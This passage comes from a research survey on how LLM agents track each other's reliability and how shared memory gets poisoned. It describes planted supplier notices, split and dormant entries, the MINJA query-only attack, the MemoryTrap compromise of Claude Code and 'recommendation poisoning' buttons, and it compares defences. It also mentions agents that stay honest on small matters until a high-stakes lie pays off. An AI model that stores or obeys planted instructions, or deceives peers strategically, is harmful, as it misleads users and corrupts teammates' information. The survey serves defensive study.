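| A random agent | 54.9% |
| The best single agent | 57.5% |
| Majority vote | 59.1% |
| The agent with the best record on similar questions | 60.7% |
| The best agent for each part of the test, picked with hindsight | 60.8% |
| A vote weighted by the records | 60.9–61.0% |

Knowing the best agent for each part of the test led to a score over three points higher than knowing the best agent overall, which supports keeping separate records for each kind of task. The gain over a plain majority vote was under two points. The central models had 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, and the smallest did as well as the largest in the weighted vote, so a developer wouldn't need a powerful model to run such a vote.

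In a separate test, the researchers changed which agent was reliable, and the records helped only when the new pattern was clear. When 90% of the cases followed the new pattern, the records raised the smallest central model's accuracy from 46.2% to 71.1% and the largest's from 71.0% to 77.0%. With an even mix of old and new patterns, they lowered the accuracy of four of the five models by two to four points. Feng and colleagues call this a faithful reflection of ambiguous evidence, and it may be, but those four models still did better without the records.

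### Getting a model to use the record

An agent could read a log of its peers' past answers and form its own opinion of them, instead of receiving a calculated score. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, found that small models mostly ignored such a log. They gave a model two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, and showed it the peers' answers from five earlier rounds. After training the model to answer correctly, they swapped the peers in the final round, so that the one with the good history gave the wrong answer.

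A model that relied on the history should have done much worse after the swap. When Qwen 2.5-3B could also read its peers' reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics problems and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on programming problems. It was judging the answers themselves, but not very independently, and when both peers were wrong its accuracy fell to 48.7% on mathematics and 32.4% on programming.

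The researchers' remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, has two steps. The model first sees only the history, writes a profile of each peer and names the most reliable one. It then sees the profiles, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. Training rewards the model for naming the right peer as well as for giving the right answer. On the same problems, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 100% when the peers' reasoning was visible. When only their answers were visible, it rose from 73.0% to 81.1% on mathematics and from 75.7% to 89.2% on programming.

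Separating the steps was essential. When the model got the same reward for naming the reliable peer but saw everything at once, it learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers, so its mathematics score with answers alone dropped from 73.0% to 62.2%.

Larger models benefited without training. In a harder test with four peers, one argued for the correct answer and three argued for wrong ones. With the two-step method, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on difficult science questions rose from 90% to 100%. The smaller Qwen 3-8B rose from 45% to 50%, but it scored 52.5% alone, so it did worse with the peers than without them, even when it had their profiles. These percentages come from only 40 questions, each worth 2.5 points. The histories were also unusually clear, since one peer was right every time.

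### Trust weights in a discussion

Agents may also discuss a claim over several rounds. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) describes such discussions with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed for human groups. In each round, an agent's new belief is a mixture of its initial belief, its current belief and an average of the other agents' beliefs weighted by how much it trusts each one.

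Suppose one agent insists on a false claim that all the others initially reject, and everyone hears everyone else. Let *w* be the weight the others give this agent, and ψ the pull of other agents' views on each of them, compared with that of its own initial belief. From the equations in the paper, their belief in the claim eventually settles at

ψ*w* / (1 − ψ(1 − *w*))

If ψ is 0.8 and the trust weight *w* is 0.2, the others end up 44% convinced. Cutting *w* to 0.05 reduces this to 17%. But if ψ is 1, so agents keep nothing of their initial beliefs, the formula gives 100% for any weight above zero, and a lower weight only delays the result. Trust weights therefore work best when agents also keep their own evidence.

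The equations explained 85% to 98% of the variation in agents' stated beliefs in real discussions between language models, depending on the model and the task. In groups of six, an attacker that defended a wrong answer turned other agents' correct answers into wrong ones 33% of the time when all the agents were connected to each other. The rate was 65% when all messages passed through the attacker and 24% when they passed through another agent.

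An agent that summarises everything for its team is in that central position. Its readers have no other source, so they can't lower its weight relative to others, and in the model the weight doesn't change its influence. Trust weights can work only if the team's agents have another source or can reject the summariser.

Abedini and colleagues have the system's owner regularly test the agents on questions with known answers and adjust each agent's influence according to its results. They report that this limits manipulation, even by attackers who adapt to it. In a shared memory, this defense would require that attackers be unable to tell the test questions from real ones. Otherwise, they could answer the tests honestly and still give false information elsewhere.

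### Better choices without a measurable gain

An agent can learn whom to consult without giving better answers. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six copies of the same model one passage each. Two passages contained evidence for the question and four were irrelevant. Each agent answered, then revised its answer three times. Before each revision, it chose an agent and read that agent's last answer. The software used the results to keep a record of which choices helped. After 40 questions, the researchers saved these records and compared agents that had them at the start of 40 new questions with agents that did not.

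With the records, agents more often consulted another agent that held evidence, by 4.9 percentage points on Qwen3-32B and 4.1 points on Gemma-4-31B. Their final scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, hardly changed. The differences were −1.3 points on Qwen (95% interval −3.2 to +0.6) and +0.2 points on Gemma (−0.6 to +1.0).

This is partly because records gave agents on Qwen few extra chances to improve their answers. Agents with records found an answer better than their own in 20.9% of consultations, compared with 18.7% without records. When the two answers differed, they adopted the other one only about a quarter of the time. Two extra chances per hundred consultations, mostly unused, can't raise a score by much, and this experiment would probably have missed an effect that small. The comparison group also kept learning. On Gemma, its disadvantage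 in choosing agents with evidence shrank from 9.6 points in the first half to 2.2 in the second.

Choosing whom to ask can still help. On Qwen, agents that chose at random averaged 31.6 points, while those that learned whom to ask from scratch averaged 34.9. Unusually, all six agents in the experiment had the same skill and differed only in what they had read. The software needed many trials to discover something that a record of each answer's source would have shown immediately.

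### Trusting to the right degree

An agent that knows exactly how reliable a colleague is must still decide whether to rely on the colleague, check the work or do it alone. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested this choice with 324 scenarios of three decisions each. The scenarios state all the costs and probabilities, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

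GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of the scenarios, and the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. Most models reacted to evidence in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a stricter contract than it needed after a partner succeeded, and for an even stricter one after a failure.

Several models also checked too much. In 32 scenarios where an initial check wasn't worth its price, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Over half of all the models' unnecessary checks would not have been worthwhile even if they had been free, because their results could not have improved a later decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead skipped 8 of 42 worthwhile checks.

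Agents can learn which advisers are reliable through ordinary work, but some models passed up the chance. In one scenario, an agent can follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two. Reserving both costs slightly less at first, but it only shows that at least one route worked. Following one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68. In 15 scenarios of this kind, Sonnet chose the option with the lower initial cost 14 times, Haiku all 15 times, and Sol never.

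In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that a perfect record would supply. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. A developer who adds reliability scores to a shared memory should therefore also specify what to do at each score, for example by calculating when a check is worthwhile instead of leaving that decision to the model.

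### When outcomes are missing or out of date

The records in these experiments all depend on someone knowing the correct answers. Feng and colleagues varied the share of questions with feedback from 5% to 100%, and accuracy rose as that share increased. A retailer may never learn whether most of its entries were right.

An agent's track record is based on a biased sample of outcomes, because some errors are never discovered. If a retailer's buying agent wrongly records that a supplier accepts returns, the retailer finds out when the supplier refuses a delivery. But if the agent wrongly records that the supplier refuses returns, the retailer writes off the goods and never learns of the mistake. An agent whose errors discourage action can therefore keep a record with no known errors. Mittal recommends occasional tasks with known answers, which would reveal both kinds of error but take time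 to design and run.

A long record can also keep an agent's estimate high after the agent has become less reliable. After 98 correct claims and no errors, the formula gives 99%. Five wrong claims in a row only lower this to 94%. If each new outcome reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, the same five errors lower the estimate to 58%. However, with this change, even a writer that is never wrong cannot score above 92%.

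Even with faster forgetting, an agent can be honest about low-stakes matters until it can benefit from a high-stakes lie. A reader should therefore be careful about trusting an agent's high-stakes claim because its low-stakes claims were accurate. Zhou and colleagues warn that their method could lead agents to rely too much on a peer that later fails or comes under someone else's control. In their swap test, Gemini 3 Flash with the two-step method lost more than 40% of its accuracy when the previously reliable peer gave the wrong answer.

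A provider can replace the model behind an agent while its name stays the same, so that the new model is judged by the old model's record. Mittal proposes discarding the old evidence and testing the agent again whenever the version changes. Changes in an agent's access to evidence matter too. When Chu and colleagues moved the evidence to different agents, those with old records scored 1.5 points lower than those without (95% interval −2.8 to −0.2). They treat that comparison as exploratory, and their main test of whether the move changed the effect of the records was inconclusive. Still, a record should apply to a particular combination of model, tools and sources, and count for less when any of them changes.

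### What agents say about themselves and each other

Without a track record, a reader could go by what the writer claims to be good at. Two common standards for connecting agents and tools, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let an agent or tool advertise what it can do but have no field for how often it succeeds. Mittal compares the result to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and pay an average price for both. Careful providers earn nothing extra, so they stop taking care or leave the market.

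Overclaiming stops being worthwhile for an unreliable agent when the extra effort of keeping up the pretence, through tests and over repeated dealings, outweighs what the agent gains by passing for a reliable one. Any agent can easily say it is reliable, so the statement alone can't separate good agents from bad. A more useful description would give a success rate on a named test, the date of the test, the model version, the inputs on which performance drops, and an expiry date. Anyone could then repeat the test. Mittal supports the argument with proofs and a simulation that uses invented reliability figures, so there is no evidence yet of how well it would work among real agents.

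Agents can also share opinions about each other. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which agents rate each other from −1 to 1 for a particular role and situation and spread their opinions as gossip. The researchers report that this kept cooperation from collapsing in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, but that doesn't show that it would make shared entries more accurate. Gossip about a writer is also relayed knowledge, so it can change or go out of date as it spreads. The agents also preferred passing on praise to passing on criticism, which in a shared memory would make careless writers look better than they are.

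### Whose mistake was it?

The agent named on an entry may only have been the last to relay it. Suppose an agent summarises yes-or-no claims with 99% fidelity, but takes them from a writer who is right 80% of the time. About 79% of its summaries will be correct, and a record of outcomes will make it look careless. If it switches to a writer who is right 98% of the time, about 97% of its summaries will be correct, although its own work hasn't changed. The same problem arises when one agent delegates a task to a second and the second passes part of it to a third, because whoever receives the result sees only the name of the agent that passed it on.

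It is better to keep separate records of how reliably an agent observes and how reliably it relays. The first tracks how often its first-hand notes turn out to be true, and the second tracks how often its summaries match the notes they came from. A reviewer can check summaries by comparing the texts, without waiting to find out whether the supplier accepts returns. If the entry's provenance lists everyone who handled it, the returns agent can start with the buying agent's record on return rules and then allow for the reporting agent's tendency to drop conditions. If the provenance lists only the last agent, the returns agent may end up relying on the record of an agent that never saw the help page.

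## How does planted content enter shared memory and spread?

An outsider can exploit an agent's good track record. Suppose someone sends the retailer a fake supplier notice giving a new address for returned goods. The buying agent reads it and records the address in the shared memory. Weeks later the returns agent finds the entry, sees that the reliable buying agent wrote it, and sends faulty goods to that address. This is an example of memory poisoning, which the attacker carried out without access to the memory by putting text where an agent would read it.

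### Why delay and relay hide the origin

Memory poisoning often starts with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or other text so that a model follows them as if its user had given them. If the agent has no memory, the effect normally ends with the session, because the text leaves the context. An agent with a memory may save the text, and that single write can affect every later session that retrieves it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates where a user wants invoices sent. An agent without a memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the false preference may apply it to all future invoices.

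Planted text can be a false claim rather than an instruction. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports a warning from the security company Forcepoint that a web page can plant a fake supplier, support contact or security rule in an agent's memory, and the agent then presents it as fact months later.

By the time an agent acts on planted content, the page it came from may be gone. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), a check that covers one exchange at a time can't cover both the planting and the later action. Each may look normal by itself. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks. Some changed the agent's behaviour gradually or took effect only after a trigger, and these could pass step-by-step checks until their effects appeared in later interactions.

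Relaying the notice hides its origin in a different way, by replacing the attacker's return address with the buying agent's name and probably the attacker's wording with the agent's own. The buying agent recorded the notice honestly, so checking its past record wouldn't reveal a problem. If a summary then drops the source, this becomes the authority laundering that Zhan and colleagues describe.

### Ways into a memory

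Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a systematic study from June, classify attacks by what causes the agent to write. They assume an attacker who can place content where the agent will read it but can't open the memory, pose as the user or find out which model the agent runs on. Such content can enter through four channels:

- *Explicit instruction*: a text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent does.
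- *Standing policy*: the agent's own instructions tell it to save whatever seems important, and it decides that the planted text qualifies.
- *Compaction*: the agent condenses a long session, and the planted text survives in the summary.
- *Experience turned into procedure*: the agent turns a completed task into a reusable skill, including a step that the attacker introduced.

The study traces these openings to nine weaknesses. Two are in the models, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or identify which source a passage came from. Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to save and lack an instruction to keep trusted and untrusted material apart during compaction. The other five are in the surrounding software. For example, it often doesn't check what an agent decides to save before storing it.

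Dash and colleagues then tested six kinds of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. In each of 3,240 cases, the agent came across planted content during a task. The researchers checked whether the content reached the agent's memory, then asked a related question in a new session to see whether it affected the answer.

| Kind of attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used later, if stored | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used later, if stored |
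|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Instruction that waits for a common reply from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated so that compaction treats it as important | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact presented as ordinary information | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
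| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for an agent gives the chance that the whole attack works. For a false fact, this is about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on HERMES. The average over the kinds of attack that apply to each agent is about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES.

HERMES saves information more freely than OpenClaw and condenses its memory sooner. It also loads its memory into the context at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search. Dash and colleagues conclude that saving and retrieving memories eagerly helps attackers as well as agents working on long jobs. Their experiment measured only the attacks, not how much these features improve the agent's work. The two agents also differ in several ways at once, and the study used a single model and excluded memories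 shared by several users.

The third row of the table describes a deliberate way to get one source counted several times. The problem in the last row could get worse with use, because HERMES revises its procedures after using them. If a harmful step runs without an error, the agent may take that as confirmation and build later steps around it.

### What happens after the first write

Yang and colleagues followed a planted text through five memory systems. They added it once to a tool's output during an agent's first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary work in banking, travel, messaging and office administration. Every task began with a fresh context, so the text could affect later tasks only through memory. The experiment used one agent at a time, but another agent reading the same store would be in much the same position, because it would see the entry but not where it came from.

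These are the results with GPT-5.6 Luna when all the tasks in a run came from the same field of work:

| Memory system | Text stored | Text retrieved in later tasks | Attack succeeded in later tasks | Runs with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
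| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

An attack can fail even when the system stores the planted text. Graphiti stored the text almost every time, but it returns short facts about how things are related, and these often left out the planted content. Mem0 stored it less often, probably because it extracts facts from a session instead of keeping the session's text. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) found the same pattern with a different attack, where agents saved the planted content in 98% of cases on average and the only exceptions were two systems, including Mem0, that rewrite content before saving it. *Bad Memory* (2026) also reports results that vary widely across systems, models and attackers' goals.

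Rewriting gives limited protection against an attacker who prepares for it. When Yang and colleagues had a second model adapt the planted text to each memory system, Mem0 stored the text 77.4% of the time. The share of runs in which the attack later succeeded rose for all five systems, to between 30% and 71%.

The planted text also produced new entries, because an agent that acts on a false entry records what it did, and that record may repeat the false content. The researchers excluded retrieved memories from these records so that the software couldn't multiply an entry by copying it. Even so, when a later task retrieved planted content, the results included at least one of these new entries 18% to 40% of the time, depending on the system, and 37% to 63% of the time with the adapted text. As with a revoked source, deleting only the original entry would not be enough to remove the false content.

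Ordinary content in the memory weakened the attack. In another test, each memory first received an average of 48 harmless conversations. The planted text then came up less often in all five systems, and the agent with Letta never acted on it. With Memora, the attack succeeded in only 5.3% of later tasks, but it succeeded at least once in 45.2% of the runs.

That test also provides some evidence for the trade-off that Dash and colleagues suspected, though five systems are too few to establish a rule. A-MEM and Memora answered the most questions about the harmless conversations correctly (76.9% and 75.0%, compared with 64.4% to 70.2% for the others) and also had the most runs with a successful attack.

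### When the attacker is another user

If several people share an agent, one of them may be able to poison its memory by asking it questions. Early research assumed an attacker with more access. For example, AgentPoison (2024) required the attacker to write directly into the memory and a trigger to appear in the victim's later query. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA that requires neither.

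MINJA targets agents that save earlier questions and the reasoning behind the answers, then reuse them as examples. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to reason incorrectly, for example as if one patient's data were in another patient's record. The agent saves this reasoning with the attacker's questions, which look increasingly ordinary. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve these examples, reason in the same way and return the second patient's data.

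In tests with medical records, a simulated online shop and exam questions, the agent produced the misleading reasoning in response to 98.2% of the attacker's queries. It then repeated such reasoning for 76.8% of the victims' questions, an average of results ranging from 57.0% for patient records in one hospital database to 98.9% for the shop with GPT-4o. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, quote MINJA's success rate as over 70% on most datasets, but Dong and colleagues' published table shows rates that high in three of the six set-ups.

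The memories in those tests started with four records or none. The researchers mixed in 30 to 50 ordinary queries, none about the patient or product under attack. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues repeated the attack in January 2026 with six records already in memory, including two correct ones about the same patient. The success rate fell from 62% to under 7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero with Llama 3.1 8B.

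The agent retrieved only three examples per question, so the correct records competed with the planted ones for those places. When the researchers raised the limit to ten, the attack succeeded 38% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with Llama. In the GPT-4o-mini test, the memory had six earlier records and four from the attacker, so the agent probably saw nearly all of them.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records. But the number of correct records about the same subject may matter more than the total. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of unrelated queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate barely changed in the shop. On one hospital database, it fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, because questions about different patients are so alike there that unrelated records can also compete with planted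 ones. A new patient may have no correct records, however large the memory is. Similarly, a false note about the retailer's new supplier would face less competition than one about a supplier with many verified entries.

The re-examination was small, with one pair of patients and one question tested with 50 variations of the attack. It used two to four attack queries, compared with 15 on Dong and colleagues' medical and shopping tasks. It also retrieved records by counting the characters that differed between questions, while the original tests compared the questions' meaning. The 7% is therefore evidence that correct records can help a great deal, but it is not a general estimate of the risk.

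MINJA also assumes that all users share one memory. Giving each user a separate memory would block the direct route, though Dong and colleagues note that an attacker could still take over someone's account.

### MemoryTrap

Researchers at Cisco demonstrated memory poisoning on a commercial product, Claude Code. In their test, a user asked the agent to set up a software project from an untrusted source. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, the user agreed, and malicious code ran during the installation. The code overwrote the agent's memory files for all the user's projects and changed a setting that adds text to every prompt. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, an article by one of the people who found the vulnerability, calls it MemoryTrap and stresses that each step looked routine.

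The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of the memory files into the system prompt, the basic instructions that shape a model's behaviour. This gave the planted lines much more authority than an ordinary note. In a harmless trial, the agent began every answer with a phrase the researchers had chosen. After they planted false security rules, it recommended storing a secret key in the project's source code and gave no warning.

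Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which Cisco says significantly reduces the problem. Anthropic also told Cisco that it treats programs running with the user's rights as trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. Malicious code with those rights could do much harm without touching the agent's memory, but by changing the memory it could also affect the agent's advice in unrelated projects long after the installation.

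Cisco showed that the planted instructions persisted across projects, sessions and restarts, but it mentioned the spread of insecure practices to teammates only as a risk. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, an interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, describes how a poisoned memory could reach other users, or sub-agents working in the background, when agents share context. The mechanism is plausible because a sub-agent has little basis for rejecting what its lead agent passes on, but neither account reports a test of it.

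### Who uses memory poisoning in practice?

The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory is a February report on "AI recommendation poisoning" (Microsoft, 2026). Some companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the text includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests like this from 31 companies among links in email traffic. It traced the practice to freely available tools marketed for promoting websites.

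Microsoft counted attempts and did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier cases in its own Copilot. The requests also targeted personal assistants, whose memories usually serve one person.

Still, the method creates a problem for any memory that labels entries by source. The request arrives as a message from the user, who clicked the button but may never have read the request. The labelling program that Zhan and colleagues tested would therefore mark the company's advertisement as *Authorized*.

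Relaying news of the attacks has also introduced errors. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) contains an AI-generated summary that misreports the 50 requests from 31 companies as "over 50 companies". TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* attributes MINJA's success rates to the three models used in the January re-examination, but Dong and colleagues did not use those models in their main tests.

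Later in the year, IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quoted David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, as saying that attackers weren't yet using memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations came from researchers. This is compatible with Microsoft's report, since Microsoft found legitimate businesses promoting themselves and no criminals. But this is one expert's assessment, and an attack that takes effect weeks after the content is planted is easy to miss.

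Criminals have tried something similar. In May 2026, the security company Socket discovered TrapDoor, a campaign that, according to The Hacker News (2026), used more than 34 malicious software packages to steal passwords, cryptocurrency and other secrets from developers. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports that the packages also planted altered instruction files for AI coding assistants. An assistant reads such files as guidance for a project, so they can influence it much as a poisoned memory would. But the attackers placed these files directly, whereas in the memory poisoning Dash and colleagues studied, the agent itself writes the entry, based on something it has read. Neither Microsoft's report nor these accounts of TrapDoor describe an attack that spread from one agent to another through a shared memory.

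## Which defences keep corrupted entries from being acted on?

The fake notice with a new address for returned goods does no harm until the returns agent ships something there. The retailer could stop it when the buying agent saves the address, while the address is in shared memory, when the returns agent retrieves it, or when that agent books the shipment. A defence at any of these points also has to let through genuine notices from suppliers that have moved their warehouses, and these may look like the fake one.

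### Checking text before an agent saves it

The earliest defence is a filter that checks incoming text for signs of an attack. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters on their planted texts. The best one, PromptArmor, detected 67.7% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. CommandSans detected 52.3% but also flagged 45% of the harmless ones. When attacks are rare, even PromptArmor would raise mostly false alarms. If one incoming text in 1,000 were planted, it would raise about 15 false alarms for every attack it caught.

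The filters did worst on texts that read like ordinary facts or records. PromptArmor detected 84.4% of the texts with explicit signs of an attack but only 42.5% of those without, and adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help. *When Agents Remember Too Much* reports that PromptArmor, using GPT-5.4 mini, caught 85% of malicious emails worded as commands but only 6% of those worded as polite descriptions.

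A check can also examine the entry an agent wants to save and compare it with what the memory already contains. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested this and other defences on 1,227 cases with three kinds of attack:

- A *direct* attack puts the whole falsehood in one entry, for example that a company's production system has moved to an address the attacker controls.
- A *split* attack spreads it over several entries that look harmless separately. One might say that there are two systems, another that the new one is faster, and a third where to find it.
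- A *dormant* attack takes effect only in a certain situation, such as an entry that tells the agent to copy an outside address into every month-end report.

The researchers built ten agents on different models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and ran every case five times. Without an attack, the agents gave the correct response 91% to 97% of the time. With planted entries and no defence, they gave the response the attacker wanted in 54.7% (GPT-4o) to 66.9% (GPT-5) of cases. GPT-5 was also the most accurate without an attack, so a more capable model was no safer here.

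Entries that came from other agents or from tools corrupted more responses than entries that came from the user. This is a problem for shared memory, which gets much of its content from those two sources. Memory stores that kept text in intact chunks were the most vulnerable, and those that split it into separate facts were the least vulnerable.

The table gives the results for all the defences, in percent:

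| Defence | Correct without attack | Corrupted, all attacks | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 62.6 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 94.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Filter for unusually novel entries | 94.0 | 43.4 | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 |
| Consistency check before saving | 93.7 | 20.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Combination of these three approaches | 93.8 | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |
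| Model as judge before saving | 93.8 | 17.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| PromptGuard | 93.3 | 27.7 | 12.6 | 30.4 | 35.1 |
| Erase-and-check | 93.1 | 27.7 | 10.8 | 30.5 | 36.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 93.2 | 28.1 | 9.2 | 31.4 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity filter, standard | 61.3 | 58.6 | 50.5 | 45.2 | 68.8 |
| Perplexity filter, adapted | 93.2 | 30.5 | 20.7 | 28.1 | 37.0 |
| Input moderation | 93.6 | 30.8 | 14.7 | 31.6 | 39.6 |
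| Memory sanitisation | 93.0 | 27.3 | 8.4 | 29.8 | 37.0 |

The consistency check stopped most direct attacks but let through far more split and dormant ones, because a fragment or a dormant instruction contradicts nothing when the agent saves it. Ranking by source reliability, which uses records like those in the previous sections, hardly affected direct attacks but cut split ones by two thirds, probably because a split attack fails if the agent doesn't retrieve every fragment. When the agent did retrieve all the fragments together despite the checks at saving, they corrupted its response 83.6% of the time.

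The standard perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, made the agents much less useful and barely safer. Most other defences lowered accuracy by about one point. But that figure only measures responses when nobody has attacked the agent, so it may not show whether a filter would also reject a genuine change of address.

### What a stricter policy costs

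*When Agents Remember Too Much* examines this trade-off for office assistants that read emails and calendar invitations through tools. Its defence, AM-Sentry, has three policies for saving entries and an optional screen at retrieval. The loosest policy asks a model whether an entry will be useful. The middle one has the model score the entry from 0 to 1 on four points and combines the scores:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

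vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The software saves an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1, and an email from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction in such an email therefore has a vulnerability of 0.8, and the software rejects it. But contact information has a type score of only 0.1, so if the judge put the fake return address in that category, its vulnerability would be 0.08. As an essential fact, the address would also have a usefulness of at least 0.6, even with no trust at all, so the agent would save it. In tests with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this policy let in at least 70% of the malicious emails and invitations.

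Under the strictest policy, a judge model answers seven questions about each entry, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other entries. A second model call then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the judge. With three of the four models, this policy let in 15% of corrupted entries on average. With the retrieval screen added, fewer than 12% of attacks on these models succeeded from start to finish.

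To measure how much the defences reduced usefulness, the researchers had the agents answer questions and carry out tasks about a simulated working week in which some deadlines and contact details changed. With the memory system A-Mem, the strictest policy or the screen lowered the agents' answer scores by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 with most models. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, even the loosest policy made the agents less useful, because the model rejected good entries along with bad ones. Under the strictest policy, it still let in 77% of the attacks. Using a small model as judge to save money may therefore make agents both less safe and less useful. The researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence.

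### Keeping unconfirmed entries separate

An agent doesn't have to choose between trusting an entry and throwing it away. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, propose two memories. Summaries, tool outputs and notes by agents go into a candidate memory, which the software never loads into an agent's context automatically. An entry *c* moves to the trusted memory only if it meets five conditions:

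Promote(*c*) ⇔ Schema(*c*) ∧ SourceAllowed(*c*) ∧ ScopeAllowed(*c*) ∧ Auth(*c*) ≤ *A*ₘₐₓ ∧ TTL(*c*) ≤ *T*ₘₐₓ

To be promoted, an entry must fit a predefined form, come from a permitted source, apply to a permitted area, and stay within limits on its authority and lifetime. It expires when its lifetime ends. Ordinary software checks these conditions, so a model can propose an entry but can't promote it. Free-form instructions, commands and changes to permissions have no valid form, so they always fail.

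For the retailer, the form might have fields for a supplier's identifier, its return address and the date of the last confirmation. The fake notice would fit this form, and would remain a candidate only because an unsolicited email isn't a permitted source. If the retailer permitted supplier emails, the false address would go straight into trusted memory. The rule restricts the kinds of entry allowed and their sources, but it doesn't check whether an address is right.

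The same kind of check is useful when an entry moves from one agent's private memory to a shared one. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes MAPLE-Guard, a system that checks this step because another agent may then use evidence collected for a different task.

A check's result is also worth keeping after the entry is stored. *MemGuard* (2026) attaches a verifier's verdict and confidence to each entry, along with links to conflicting entries, and uses them whenever it retrieves, merges or archives entries. On four sets of programming and web tasks, it beat the best earlier memory system in all 16 comparisons, by 2.4 to 7.9 points. Filtering entries once also helped, but less. These tests measured how well agents learned from experience and involved no attacker.

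### Scoring an update without a judge

Meng, Narvekar and colleagues (2026), in *EQUIMEM*, assume that any agent might be dishonest and designate no source as permitted. Their system, EquiMem, is for teams of agents that debate a question over several rounds and save their findings in a shared memory. In each round, one agent (the contributor) proposes an update and the others act as auditors.

EquiMem has no model as judge because a judge can make the same mistakes as the agents it judges. A confident contributor can get a false entry past hesitant auditors, while confident auditors can veto a correct but tentative one. Meng and colleagues therefore describe the debate as a game and look for a score that no participant can control. The contributor's payoff is

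*u*ᶜ = P(saved) × influence − detectability

and an auditor's is

*u*ᵃ = alignment − effort

where alignment measures how well the update fits the existing memory. An equilibrium is a situation in which no participant can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In the equilibrium the researchers want, the contributor can't give an update more influence without making it easier to detect, and an auditor can't save effort without weakening the evidence it provides. But the game has bad equilibria too, for example one in which every auditor approves everything without looking. Since these arise when the auditors' votes decide the outcome, EquiMem ignores votes and measures what the update would do to the memory.

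For a memory that retrieves by similarity, the calculation has four steps:

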